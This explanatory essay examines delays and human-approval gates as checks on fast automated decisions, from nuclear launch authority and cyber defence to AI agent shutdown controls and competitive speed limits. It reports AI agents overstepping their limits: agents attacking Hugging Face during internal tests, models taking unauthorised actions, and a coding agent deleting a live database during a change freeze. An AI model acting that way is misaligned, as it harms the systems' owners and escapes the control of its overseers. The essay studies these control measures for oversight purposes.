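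Italy tested this in 1935. Ethiopia had asked the League for help in January, after a clash near the border of Italian Somaliland. While diplomats discussed the dispute, Italy shipped troops and supplies to East Africa, and on 3 October it invaded. Four days later, the Council found that Italy had gone to war in violation of Article 12. Other members then imposed sanctions that excluded oil, and lifted them the following July, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

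The delay lasted for months, far longer than any AI circuit breaker would. It failed because Italy wanted the war and used the time to prepare for it. Cooling-off periods are designed for governments that are angry or confused, and they do little to change the mind of a government that has already decided to attack.

### Taking missiles off alert

Nuclear weapons shrink the time for a decision to minutes. A missile silo can't move, so an enemy knows where to aim. A government that waits to see whether an attack is real may lose its land-based missiles before it can use them. Scharre describes the resulting incentive to "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. If the sensors are wrong, the launch starts a nuclear war.

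De-alerting, or taking missiles off high alert, would make such a hasty launch physically impossible. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued for this in a 1997 article in *Scientific American*. Crews might store the warheads separately, or technicians might disable each missile so that someone had to visit the silo before it could fire. Getting the missiles ready again would take hours or days. There was a partial precedent in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and some older missiles off alert and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar steps.

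De-alerting resembles a speed bump more than a circuit breaker because the delay applies all the time. Nobody has to measure escalation or decide when it has gone too far, and an aggressor has no trigger to stay below.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could set off a race to put them back on. The Pentagon considered lowering alert levels in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review but concluded that doing so could give an adversary a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete.

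Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready. During a crisis, country A starts at 6 a.m. and country B finds out at noon and starts then. The next day, between 6 a.m. and noon, A can launch its missiles and B cannot. If B expects this, it will want to start at the first sign of trouble, and so will A. Each may then see the other's preparations as proof that an attack is coming. If both countries had kept their missiles ready all along, neither would have had to decide when to start preparing them.

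The danger of those six hours depends on what other weapons B has. If A could destroy all of B's nuclear weapons in that time, it might be tempted to try. If B has submarines hidden at sea with missiles that can destroy A's cities, A gains very little from its head start. De-alerting missiles in silos is therefore much safer for a country that has other weapons an attacker can't reach. But such a country already has less need to launch its silo missiles quickly.

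### Why confidence can slow things down

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies this reasoning to automation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government confident of this can wait when it receives a doubtful warning, because it will be able to respond even if the warning is true. It would gain little from a machine that launches within seconds, and it would risk a catastrophic error. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first attack has more reason to take that risk.

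Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees some signs of this pattern. Senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of the nuclear system, and the air force said in 2016 that it planned to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber. He thinks more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting, but he calls this an empirical question for the coming years. Russia, which has shown interest in nuclear-armed drones, fits the theory only loosely, since it has a huge nuclear arsenal. Horowitz attributes its interest to having weaker conventional forces than the US.

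Other motives could push a secure country towards automation. Horowitz notes that an autocrat who doesn't trust his officers may prefer a machine that can't refuse an order. A government might also fear losing a fast conventional war before it had time to decide anything about nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to use them.

Automation can also make leaders more confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. According to most accounts, Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, would contact the military's general staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. As described, it gave leaders a chance to intervene but went ahead if they didn't respond, whereas an authorisation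 gate would have kept waiting. Leaders who trusted such a system might feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, because they could count on retaliation even if they died. But a false detection combined with a communications failure could have started a war.

AI could weaken a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack if it made hidden weapons easier to find. Software could combine data from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming attack possible. Launchers can move after a drone spots them and before a missile arrives, and monitoring the oceans would take enormous numbers of sensors with better batteries than exist today. But a country may respond even to an imagined threat. Scharre thinks that China has been building more nuclear weapons partly because American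 drones, satellites and other technology make it feel vulnerable.

Faster software can also give people more time. If missiles will land in 20 minutes and analysts need ten to check the warning, the president has ten minutes left to decide. If AI checks it in two minutes, the president has 18. Horowitz and Scharre see this as a possible benefit, provided the software is reliable. Its reliability is hard to establish because there are no real nuclear attacks to train it on. Scharre would prefer to have AI argue that a warning is a false alarm, so that officers can check each possible explanation.

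If Horowitz is right, protecting a country's ability to retaliate may do more to slow nuclear decisions than a treaty that requires a pause. A government can do this alone, without trusting its rivals. However, new submarines or missiles may frighten those rivals into speeding up their own systems.

### What states have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. France and the UK have made similar statements. Scharre would like Russia to make a similar commitment and all five countries to explain how they put it into practice.

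These promises amount to an authorisation gate on nuclear launches, but they don't set a minimum time for the person to decide. They are also easiest for secure countries to make. Horowitz points out that a country that fears losing its leaders in a sudden attack may refuse to give up automatic retaliation. Scharre notes that a country that considers automated launches unwise would avoid them whatever its rivals did, so it gives up almost nothing by promising. A country that paused in the middle of a battle would give up much more.

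US policy on other weapons is looser. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The review can delay a new weapon's introduction by months, but it doesn't delay the weapon's response in combat. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that US officers often talk of keeping people in the loop, but that this is not official policy for weapons in general.

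Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade at the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. They adopted non-binding principles in 2019. The current group of government experts is drafting elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. No treaty had emerged as the conference approached. The drafts have focused on human control and on limits to where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may be used. A minimum delay before the weapon fires has not been a central demand.

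On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The idea has precedents. CNAS describes the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their warships and set up regular consultations. Horowitz suggests a similar agreement under which countries would share information about autonomous systems, but he says the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

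The new channel could help one government explain that a drone attack was an accident. It doesn't require either side to hold its fire while they talk, and a phone call is of little use if the fighting is over in seconds.

| Commitment | What has to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan treaties, from 1913 | War between the two countries | Until the report, usually within a year of the investigation's start |
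| League Covenant, Article 12 | War between members | Three months after a decision or report |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Until a person decides, with no minimum time |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Development and fielding of some autonomous weapons | Until senior officials approve |
| UN talks in Geneva | Nothing so far | No wait |
| US–China AI-incident channel | Nothing | No wait |

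Of the modern commitments, only the nuclear ones require the attack itself to wait for a person's decision. A false alarm one night in September 1983 showed what such a requirement can achieve. A new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He called the radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

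Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at about 50 per cent. He had only a few minutes and no guaranteed pause, but he was free to reject the machine's warning. People don't always use that freedom. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed problems it failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

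## Where can a cyber response wait for a person?

A trading halt stops both buyers and sellers, but no regulator can make someone who has broken into a company's network wait. While the company's cyber defences pause for a person's decision, the intruder can go on copying files.

The harm from waiting that minute depends on what the intruder is doing. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025) lists Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that got into US military, government and infrastructure systems in Guam and elsewhere, in its overview of the country's new cyber defence laws. The overview describes this kind of intrusion as preparation for a future crisis. An hour's discussion does little harm if the intruder has been hiding for months, but an intruder copying a customer database at 50 megabytes a second would take 180 gigabytes in that hour.

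### Four responses

The case for waiting also depends on whether the defender can undo a response and whose systems the response affects. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a July 2026 paper on AI in software security, Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important test, because a mistake that people can undo does limited harm. Ownership matters too, because a defender can repair only the systems it controls.

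| Response | Whose systems | How to undo it | What a wait costs | What a wait can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from an outside address | The defender's | Lift the block or let it expire | Data keep leaving | Cutting off a genuine customer or supplier |
| Isolate a machine | The defender's | Reconnect it | The intruder moves on to other machines | Losing an important machine to a false alarm |
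| Shut down a service | The defender's, but customers rely on it | Restart it, perhaps hours later | Damage spreads through the service | An outage worse than the attack |
| Strike back at another network | Someone else's | Often impossible | The attacker's computer keeps running | Harm to an innocent owner, or a dispute between countries |

A mistaken block that expires after an hour is a nuisance. Isolating a machine is harder to judge because the harm depends on what the machine does. A laptop matters less than the server that runs a hospital's laboratory. Ghanem would let software isolate a machine in live use only if the organisation has a tested way to restore it automatically. Otherwise a person should approve the isolation.

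Ghanem does not classify retaliation, but it does badly on both tests. The attacking computer may belong to another victim, and the defender cannot undo any damage to it. Waiting also does less harm when the defender can block that computer's traffic while people decide whether to do anything more.

### The action envelope

Some decisions can't wait even a few minutes, so Ghanem proposes that people make them in advance. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which lists what software may do without asking and sets limits on each action. Everything in it must be reversible quickly enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. The software takes these actions immediately, but people can veto an action or halt the software, and they check a sample of actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait at an authorisation gate. If such an action can't wait, the software may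 not take it.

Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a theft takes two minutes and a review takes ten, the theft will be over before anyone can approve a response. The organisation then has to authorise the response in advance or do without it.

Under Ghanem's rules, software may sort and rank security alerts with almost no supervision, because this changes nothing on the network. It may block an address if the block expires automatically. It is not allowed to decide to retrain the system that detects attacks, because an intruder could have planted the training data.

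An intruder may also know what is in the envelope. Suppose a company's software isolates any laptop that shows signs of a virus. An intruder could plant those signs on 500 laptops and cause the software to shut the company down. Ghanem's criteria therefore include whether an adversary can influence the information that triggers an action, and he recommends rate limits on automatic blocking. A similar limit of five laptops an hour would leave the other 495 connected until a person had checked them.

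Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample will catch more errors than approving every one, because people who approve a long series of mostly correct actions stop looking carefully. Earlier research on how people supervise reliable machines supports this, but Ghanem's paper reports no experiment, and he presents the prediction as a hypothesis to be tested.

There is better evidence that software can do useful defensive work alone. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which programs had to find and repair software flaws without human help. According to Ghanem, the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those. He would let software release its repairs to only a few computers at first, after independent checks and with an automatic way to withdraw them.

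### One intrusion, minute by minute

Suppose the head of security at a furniture maker writes an envelope that lets software block an outside address or slow a connection for up to an hour, and isolate up to five office laptops an hour. The software may not isolate the server that takes customers' orders, because reconnecting that server takes half a day, and it may not act on anyone else's computers. One night an intruder gets in with a stolen password.

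| Time | What the intruder does | What the defender does | Under the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 a.m. | Starts copying files from a laptop to an outside address at 50 megabytes a second | Nothing yet | – |
| 2.03 | Continues copying | Software notices and blocks the address | Allowed |
| 2.04 | Switches to a second address | Software isolates the laptop | Allowed |
| 2.05 | Starts copying from the order server, which he had already reached | Software cuts his copying speed to a tenth and pages the engineer on call | Slowing allowed, isolation needs approval |
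| 2.17 | Is still copying, at 5 megabytes a second | Engineer approves isolation, and software disconnects the server | Approved |
| 2.30 | Has lost his connection | Engineer traces the stolen files to a dentist's computer abroad, which the intruder had hijacked, and tells the police | Wiping that computer is forbidden |
| 9.00 | – | Head of security reviews the software's actions | Check afterwards |

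The engineer needed 12 minutes to wake up, log in, read the evidence and decide. In that time the intruder could have copied 36 gigabytes from the server at full speed, but at a tenth of the speed he got 3.6. The software couldn't make the decision for her, but a reversible action reduced the harm done during the wait. A firm whose software could only give advice would have needed her for the first block as well, and the laptop would have gone on copying for another 12 minutes.

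Ghanem adds that a person should form a judgement before seeing what the software recommends. Otherwise she may just agree with it, as people often did in the experiment with a very reliable computer aid. But forming her own judgement takes time, and an engineer woken at 2 a.m. while an attacker is stealing files will be tempted to click "approve".

### Japan's rule for entering an attacker's computer

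Police in Japan may now enter a hostile computer remotely and delete the malicious software on it, or order its administrator to do so. Parliament passed the laws permitting this in May 2025, and they took effect on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.

Under the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's text of the Active Cyber Defense Bill, specially designated officers may act against a hostile computer only when they urgently need to prevent serious harm to people or property, and they must first get approval from an independent oversight commission. They can act without approval if the hostile computer is already sending traffic that seriously disrupts an important computer, or threatens to, or if another special circumstance leaves no time to get it. They must then promptly notify the commission, which checks whether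 they acted properly and can recommend changes. *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (Sasakawa Peace Foundation, 2025) reports that the lower house made minor revisions before passing the bill.

The exception covers the most obvious emergency, an attack in progress, so officers need advance approval mainly when they want to disable a computer before it attacks. A few hours' delay usually does less harm at that stage. It may also prevent more mistakes, because there is less evidence that the computer is hostile.

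The bill lets officers skip the commission in an emergency, but they must still consult the foreign minister before they act unless there is good reason to think the computer is in Japan. This could apply to most cases, since the National Cybersecurity Office reports that 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic police observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses. The bill does not require the minister's consent or set a minimum time for the consultation, so a short phone call might be enough.

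Ministers have reason to care because deleting software on a computer abroad could violate another country's sovereignty. Yamaguchi (2025), in a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that governments disagree about which cyber operations violate sovereignty. He thinks international law could still justify Japan's measures as a response to a serious attack. To keep them lawful, he recommends preparing graduated plans for different kinds of attack and testing measures beforehand so their effects stay within the intended limits. Like an action envelope, these steps shift some of the work to before the emergency.

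Japan's government has partly adopted this approach. In December 2025 its National Security Council issued guidelines for dealing with attack campaigns, in which one actor repeatedly attacks particular organisations or industries using the same methods or infrastructure. The council discusses a policy for responding to the campaign, so officers facing a later attack may already know what ministers want. The bill also lets the prime minister order the armed forces to respond to some highly organised foreign attacks. The order must specify which attacks and computers it covers, what the forces may do and for how long.

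The laws are too new for anyone to know how long approval takes. In *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the security company Recorded Future expects, with moderate confidence, that the main constraint will be connecting clues from different victims quickly enough to recognise a campaign. New government powers to collect and act on communications data could help, but they don't take effect until November 2027.

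### Stopping one's own agents

An organisation can switch off its own AI agents if they cause trouble, which gives it an advantage over the victim of an outside attack. On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on controlling agents, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

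CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown that lets staff rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, so emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, according to Gulf News's account of the advice.

DIGIT reports that the NCSC's advice distinguishes between agents whose actions people approve beforehand, agents that people monitor and can intervene to stop or correct, and agents that operate without human review. The NCSC does not ask for a person to approve every action, and the right choice depends partly on what could happen if an agent misbehaves. For riskier uses, it recommends human oversight, technical limits on the agent, real-time monitoring and named people or groups responsible for what the agent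 does.

The NCSC and partner agencies had issued stricter guidance in May. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during internal security tests. The attack involved far more activity than a person could have reviewed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. At ten seconds per item, a person would need eight days without a break to look at them all.

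The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report and press accounts, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. Even a switch that could stop every agent in a second would have helped little until someone knew which agents to stop. Dropping an approval step would have saved minutes or hours, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its agents as the likely source.

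According to Gulf News, OpenAI also says staff should pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The activity should therefore stop even if the people responsible are asleep. The rule still gives agents up to half an hour to do damage, and it applies only if an alert goes off.

Organisations can test their emergency controls before they need them. Homeland Security Newswire recommends "stand-down drills", which check that agents told to stop have stopped all activity and lost access to other systems. The drills should test agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together.

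### Making the intruder wait

Switching off an agent may not stop what it has already started. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, leaving staff to find out whether they can still stop the payment. A hold on the payment gives them time to do so. It also slows an outside thief, because the money leaves only when the bank's computer sends it.

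In the UK, banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, and many payments arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have allowed a bank to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours past that deadline if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The extra time is to make enquiries with the customer or others, such as the police. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

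Suppose a thief uses a clerk's stolen password to send £40,000 to a new account at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday. Without a hold, he could move the money on by 5.05. If the bank holds the payment, it can phone the clerk on Wednesday morning, and the thief can't shorten that wait with faster software.

This kind of hold works only if the bank suspects fraud, and the bank will sometimes suspect honest customers. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and the bank's checks flag 90 of those along with one in every thousand honest payments. The bank then holds about 1,000 honest payments to catch 90 fraudulent ones, or roughly 11 for each, and one of those honest payments may be for a house purchase.

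Some cryptocurrency services let customers put a fixed delay, such as 48 hours, on every withdrawal from an account. This speed bump applies even when nobody suspects a theft. The delay is useful because owners usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, but the owner has to hear about the withdrawal in time to cancel it. If the warning goes to an email account that the thief also controls, the thief can wait out the delay and take the money.

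A delay can protect data from deletion too. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had a stored copy. A storage service that keeps deleted files for two weeks offers similar protection against an intruder, as long as the intruder can't turn that feature off.

Theft of information is harder to reverse, because the thief keeps a copy whatever the owner does later. Limiting how fast accounts can read records can slow the thief down. If each employee's account can open no more than 200 customer records an hour, an intruder with one account needs 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to copy a million records. A clerk who looks up 40 customers a day would never reach the limit. But an intruder with 100 stolen accounts could copy all the records in 50 hours.

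## Can a speed limit keep an advice-only actor competitive?

A cap on how fast each account can read records slows a data thief but not an ordinary clerk. A speed limit between competitors would ideally likewise slow a firm whose software acts alone while barely affecting a firm whose people approve everything. Whether it can depends mainly on how long the delay is compared with the time a person takes to decide. Competitors might also cheat, but even if everyone obeys the limit, it can fail to help the firm that relies on human approval.

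### The speed ratio

The following model is only an illustration, with invented times. Two firms compete by responding to each other over and over. The advice-only firm needs time h for each response, because someone has to read the software's advice, decide and act. The autonomous firm needs time m. A speed limit adds a delay D to every response by either firm. For each response by the advice-only firm, its rival can make

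(h + D) / (m + D)

responses. The table shows this speed ratio when h is 60 seconds and m is one millisecond.

| Added delay | Advice-only firm's response | Autonomous firm's response | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 60,000 |
| 350 microseconds, as on IEX | 60.00035 seconds | 0.00135 seconds | about 44,000 |
| 5 seconds, similar to Betfair's delay | 65 seconds | 5.001 seconds | 13 |
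| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 60.001 seconds | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.1 |
| 15 minutes, as long as a US market halt | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.07 |

The delay needed to bring the ratio down to a target R is (h − Rm)/(R − 1). For a ratio of 2, the delay is h − 2m, or 59.998 seconds, which is about as long as the human decision. A ratio of 1.1 requires a delay about ten times as long as the decision.

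Under a five-second delay, a program that responded in a microsecond instead of a millisecond would gain almost nothing, so nobody would have much reason to pay for the extra speed. But the delay needed grows with the time humans take to decide. If the advice-only firm sends its decisions to a committee that takes a day, only a delay of about a day brings the ratio down to 2.

With a 15-minute delay, the advice-only firm stays nearly even with its rival, but it takes 16 times as long to respond as it would with no limit, and its customers have to wait too.

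### Responding first

The ratio applies to a long contest with many moves. In a race for a single prize, such as the last cheap batch of steel, an equal delay doesn't change the outcome, because the advice-only firm still arrives 59.999 seconds after its rival. The same was true of the small investor's cancellation on IEX.

Periodic batching does help if the interval is long enough for people to respond, for example if the steel seller collects bids for ten minutes and then accepts the highest.

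The effect of a delay also depends on whether people can think during it. In the formula, the delay starts after the firm has decided. A rule could instead forbid any response until 60 seconds after the event. The person would then use that minute to decide while the machine waited, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 2. A minimum response time therefore gives people the same protection with at most half the waiting, but it requires someone to record when each event happened.

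### What equal delays leave unequal

The formula also assumes that each action has to wait for the result of the last, as in a negotiation. When actions are independent, their delays can overlap. If a firm has 1,000 suppliers to pay, its software can submit all the payments within a second, and they all go through after a 15-minute delay. A clerk who approves one payment a minute needs almost 17 hours, so the delay removes little of the software's advantage for this kind of work.

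Even when each step of a task depends on the one before, a firm can run many agents on different tasks. Under a 15-minute delay, one agent can act four times an hour, but 1,200 agents together could still act once every 0.75 seconds on average.

A quota for each firm would close this gap better than a delay on each action. If no firm could make more than 60 purchases an hour, one busy employee could match any number of agents. But the quota would also slow down harmless work by software, and somebody would have to determine which agents belong to which firm.

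Software can also keep planning while it waits. If each reply takes one millisecond to work out, it could prepare replies to 900,000 possible moves by its rival during a 15-minute pause. The advice-only firm can run the same software during that time, but its employee can consider only about 15 of the replies. The delay equalises the number of moves each side makes more than how thoroughly each side prepares them. That difference is probably small when a firm is buying office chairs and large when two sides are planning a battle.

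A speed limit that covers only some moves also leaves the autonomous firm with an advantage. If one move in ten triggers a 15-minute delay, the autonomous firm is 1.7 times as fast as the advice-only firm. If one in a hundred does, it is 7.7 times as fast, and at one in a thousand, 68 times. An autonomous firm can choose to keep its share of delayed moves low. If purchases above £10,000 need approval, for example, its software can place 50 orders of £9,900 without breaking the rule. An advice-only firm can split its orders too, but someone must spend a minute on each one.

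Finally, the time people take is partly a choice. An employee who approves everything without reading might need five seconds per action instead of 60. This makes her firm 12 times as fast if there is no speed limit, but only 6 per cent faster if every action is delayed by 15 minutes. A long delay removes most of the competitive advantage of careless approval, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to read carefully, and employees may still approve without reading because they are bored.

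### When the rival is also more skilled

Comparing the two firms by their speed ratio assumes that they make equally good decisions. An autonomous rival might also make better decisions, and a delay affects that advantage differently from an advantage in speed. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how approval delays affect agents with different levels of skill.

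In the simulation's digital setting, an agent searches for improvements among 1,000 ideas, of which 900 are dead ends and 100 might be useful. The agent already knows about ten of those 100. It can test some ideas only after confirming others. Each test takes one unit of time, whichever agent runs it. A capable agent picks the best available idea 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a regular agent picks the best one 10 per cent of the time. Luuk measured how long each took to find every improvement within its reach.

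An agent's chance of picking a useful idea at each step is β + (1 − β)r, where β is its skill (0.9 or 0.1) and r is the share of available ideas that are useful. When useful ideas are rare, nearly all successes come from skill, so the capable agent can be at most about nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). Luuk then gated the ten ideas that unlock the most others, so testing each one took 20 units instead of one. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

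| | Regular agent | Capable agent | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 90.3 units | 10.5 units | 8.6 | about 80 units |
| Ten gates | 146 units | 51.5 units | 2.8 | about 95 units |

Luuk concludes that gates hurt the most capable agents most. He argues that this is because they rank ideas by gain per unit of time, put off the gated ones, and then have to face them all at the end. Another reason is that the same wait is a larger percentage of a short search than of a long one.

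The gates, though, delayed the regular agent by about 56 units of time, compared with 41 for the capable agent. The capable agent's relative advantage shrank, but its lead grew, so it would still have won a race for a single prize.

The gates had a weaker effect in a setting meant to resemble laboratory work, where the capable agent's advantage dropped from 8.9 to 5.5 times. An ordinary test took 100 units there and a gated one took 500, only a fivefold increase, compared with a 20-fold increase in the digital setting.

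Luuk's simulation models skill at search, not reaction time. Both agents run tests at the same speed and wait equally long at each gate. He doesn't test the case of an advice-only firm that has the same AI model and skill as its rival but loses a minute at every step while a person reads the advice. He also leaves out competitive races, so neither agent can take an improvement before the other finds it. His result supports the general idea that delays shrink a relative advantage, but it doesn't show whether a firm's staff will keep up.

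Each agent in the simulation also tests one idea at a time. Luuk acknowledges that parallel experiments allow more tests but argues that they often can't shorten a chain in which each test depends on the one before. His gates are therefore more useful against a long sequential project than against a thousand separate payments.

He advises developers to keep models in an "advisory" mode by default and to require explicit approval before they act. He also warns that firms face commercial pressure to remove approval gates because of the delay they cause. A firm that adopts a gate alone gives its rivals an advantage, so a delay that binds every firm gives each less reason to drop its own gate.

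### How people bid against machines

People may compete differently when they know their rival is a machine. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) tested this with 1,395 participants in an auction that tempts people to bid too much.

Two players competed for a prize of 100 points by raising a shared bid in steps of five. At the end of a round, each player paid their own last bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only five if she bids 105 and wins. Her rival then faces the same choice, so the bids can climb far past the value of the prize. Each pair played 30 rounds.

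The researchers varied what participants read about their opponent separately from which opponent they faced, which let them separate the effect of the description from the effect of how the opponent played. Every description was true. Some participants read that they were playing a human, some an AI trained to imitate humans, and some an AI trained to play optimally. Others read that the opponent was one of two types, or just "an opponent".

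Telling participants that they faced or might face a human raised the median closing price by 6.7 points, while a description that mentioned an optimising machine lowered it by 8.8 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 points. Calling the opponent "an AI" or describing it as an imitator of humans made no detectable difference. The descriptions seemed to affect how often people raised their own bid while already ahead, rather than how often they bid again when behind.

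A person who competes less fiercely against a machine might therefore save money in a contest like this one. But both sides made a profit in only 5.1 per cent of pairs that included an AI agent, compared with 14.9 per cent of human pairs. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns to win cheaply, which the agents seldom did. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the agents' training on games between 206 human pairs, of which only 28 ended with a profit for both players.

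The experiment provides little evidence about machine speed, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents human-like response times and did not test an opponent that answers in a millisecond. The agents were slower than people, with a median of 1.07 seconds per bid compared with 0.68. When people who had been told nothing played other people, a faster bid by the opponent had no measurable effect on whether they carried on.

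People used little of the time they had to think, which is relevant to speed limits. The player who was behind had ten seconds to bid or give up, but people typically bid in less than one. They also responded more slowly to the optimising agent than to human opponents, perhaps because the agent itself was slower or because of its style of play.

### Chess with days to think

In correspondence chess, people who take advice from machines compete against each other. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players consult chess engines, programs that analyse positions and recommend moves, but the player decides which move to send. Its standard rules give each player 50 days for every ten moves, an average of five days a move.

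Decisive games have almost disappeared from top-level correspondence chess over the past 15 years. The winner of the 2009–2011 world championship final won six of his 16 games (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*). The 2015–2018 champion won three (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*), and Jon Edwards took the 2020–2022 title with two wins and 14 draws (*32nd ICCF WC statistics*).

In that final, 119 of 136 games (87.5 per cent) were drawn. A single player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without his games the draw rate was 97 per cent.

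The next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players shared the title. The grandmaster Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate in many tournaments at around 98 per cent. He organised a trial of a scoring system that separates players by awarding different points for different kinds of draw.

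These results suggest that people with engine advice and days to think rarely make a losing mistake. Some players probably send whatever move their engine recommends, which makes them effectively autonomous. A federation that allows engines has no reason to stop them. If careful human judgement were a serious handicap, players who relied on it would regularly lose to these players, but the draw rates are too high for that.

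The results don't show that people contribute anything, because a 98 per cent draw rate would also be expected if every player copied the engine. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, insists that better computers did not decide his title. He describes his new opening ideas and long-term manoeuvres as "human inspired and directed", with computers checking them, and thinks engines still plan poorly when the structure of a position is fixed. But he is describing his own victory, which depended on two wins.

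Chess also has features that protect a slow player. The players take turns, so nobody can make a thousand moves while the opponent thinks, and each game has one board, so extra agents can't start contests elsewhere. A strong defence can usually hold a draw, which hides differences in skill that might decide a contest for customers or territory. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that the game was much more decisive before strong engines, when Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. The article describes correspondence chess as an early warning for other disciplines.

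A firm that keeps people in charge for safety may only need to draw with its autonomous rivals, so its staff need not improve on the software's advice every time. Dronov's unfinished games point to a different weakness, which longer deadlines can't remove. An advice-only actor depends on particular people, so it needs someone ready to take over from them.

### Do agents outcompete advisers?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, is the best-known argument that advice-only actors will lose. Gwern was responding to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that people use advanced AI much as they use Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets them decide whether to take it. He calls such a system a tool AI, and one that acts on its own an agent AI. He expects agents to win because they are more useful in business and become more intelligent.

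His point about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a person accounts for half the time it takes to make a trade, faster software can at most double the overall speed. As the software gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and her employer gains more by removing her from the process.

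A speed limit works well for this part of the problem if the delay is long enough. In the illustration, the person accounts for nearly all of the firm's 60-second response time without a limit. With a 15-minute delay, she accounts for one minute in 16, so removing her makes the firm at most 7 per cent faster. Better software can't increase that gain, because the delay stays the same.

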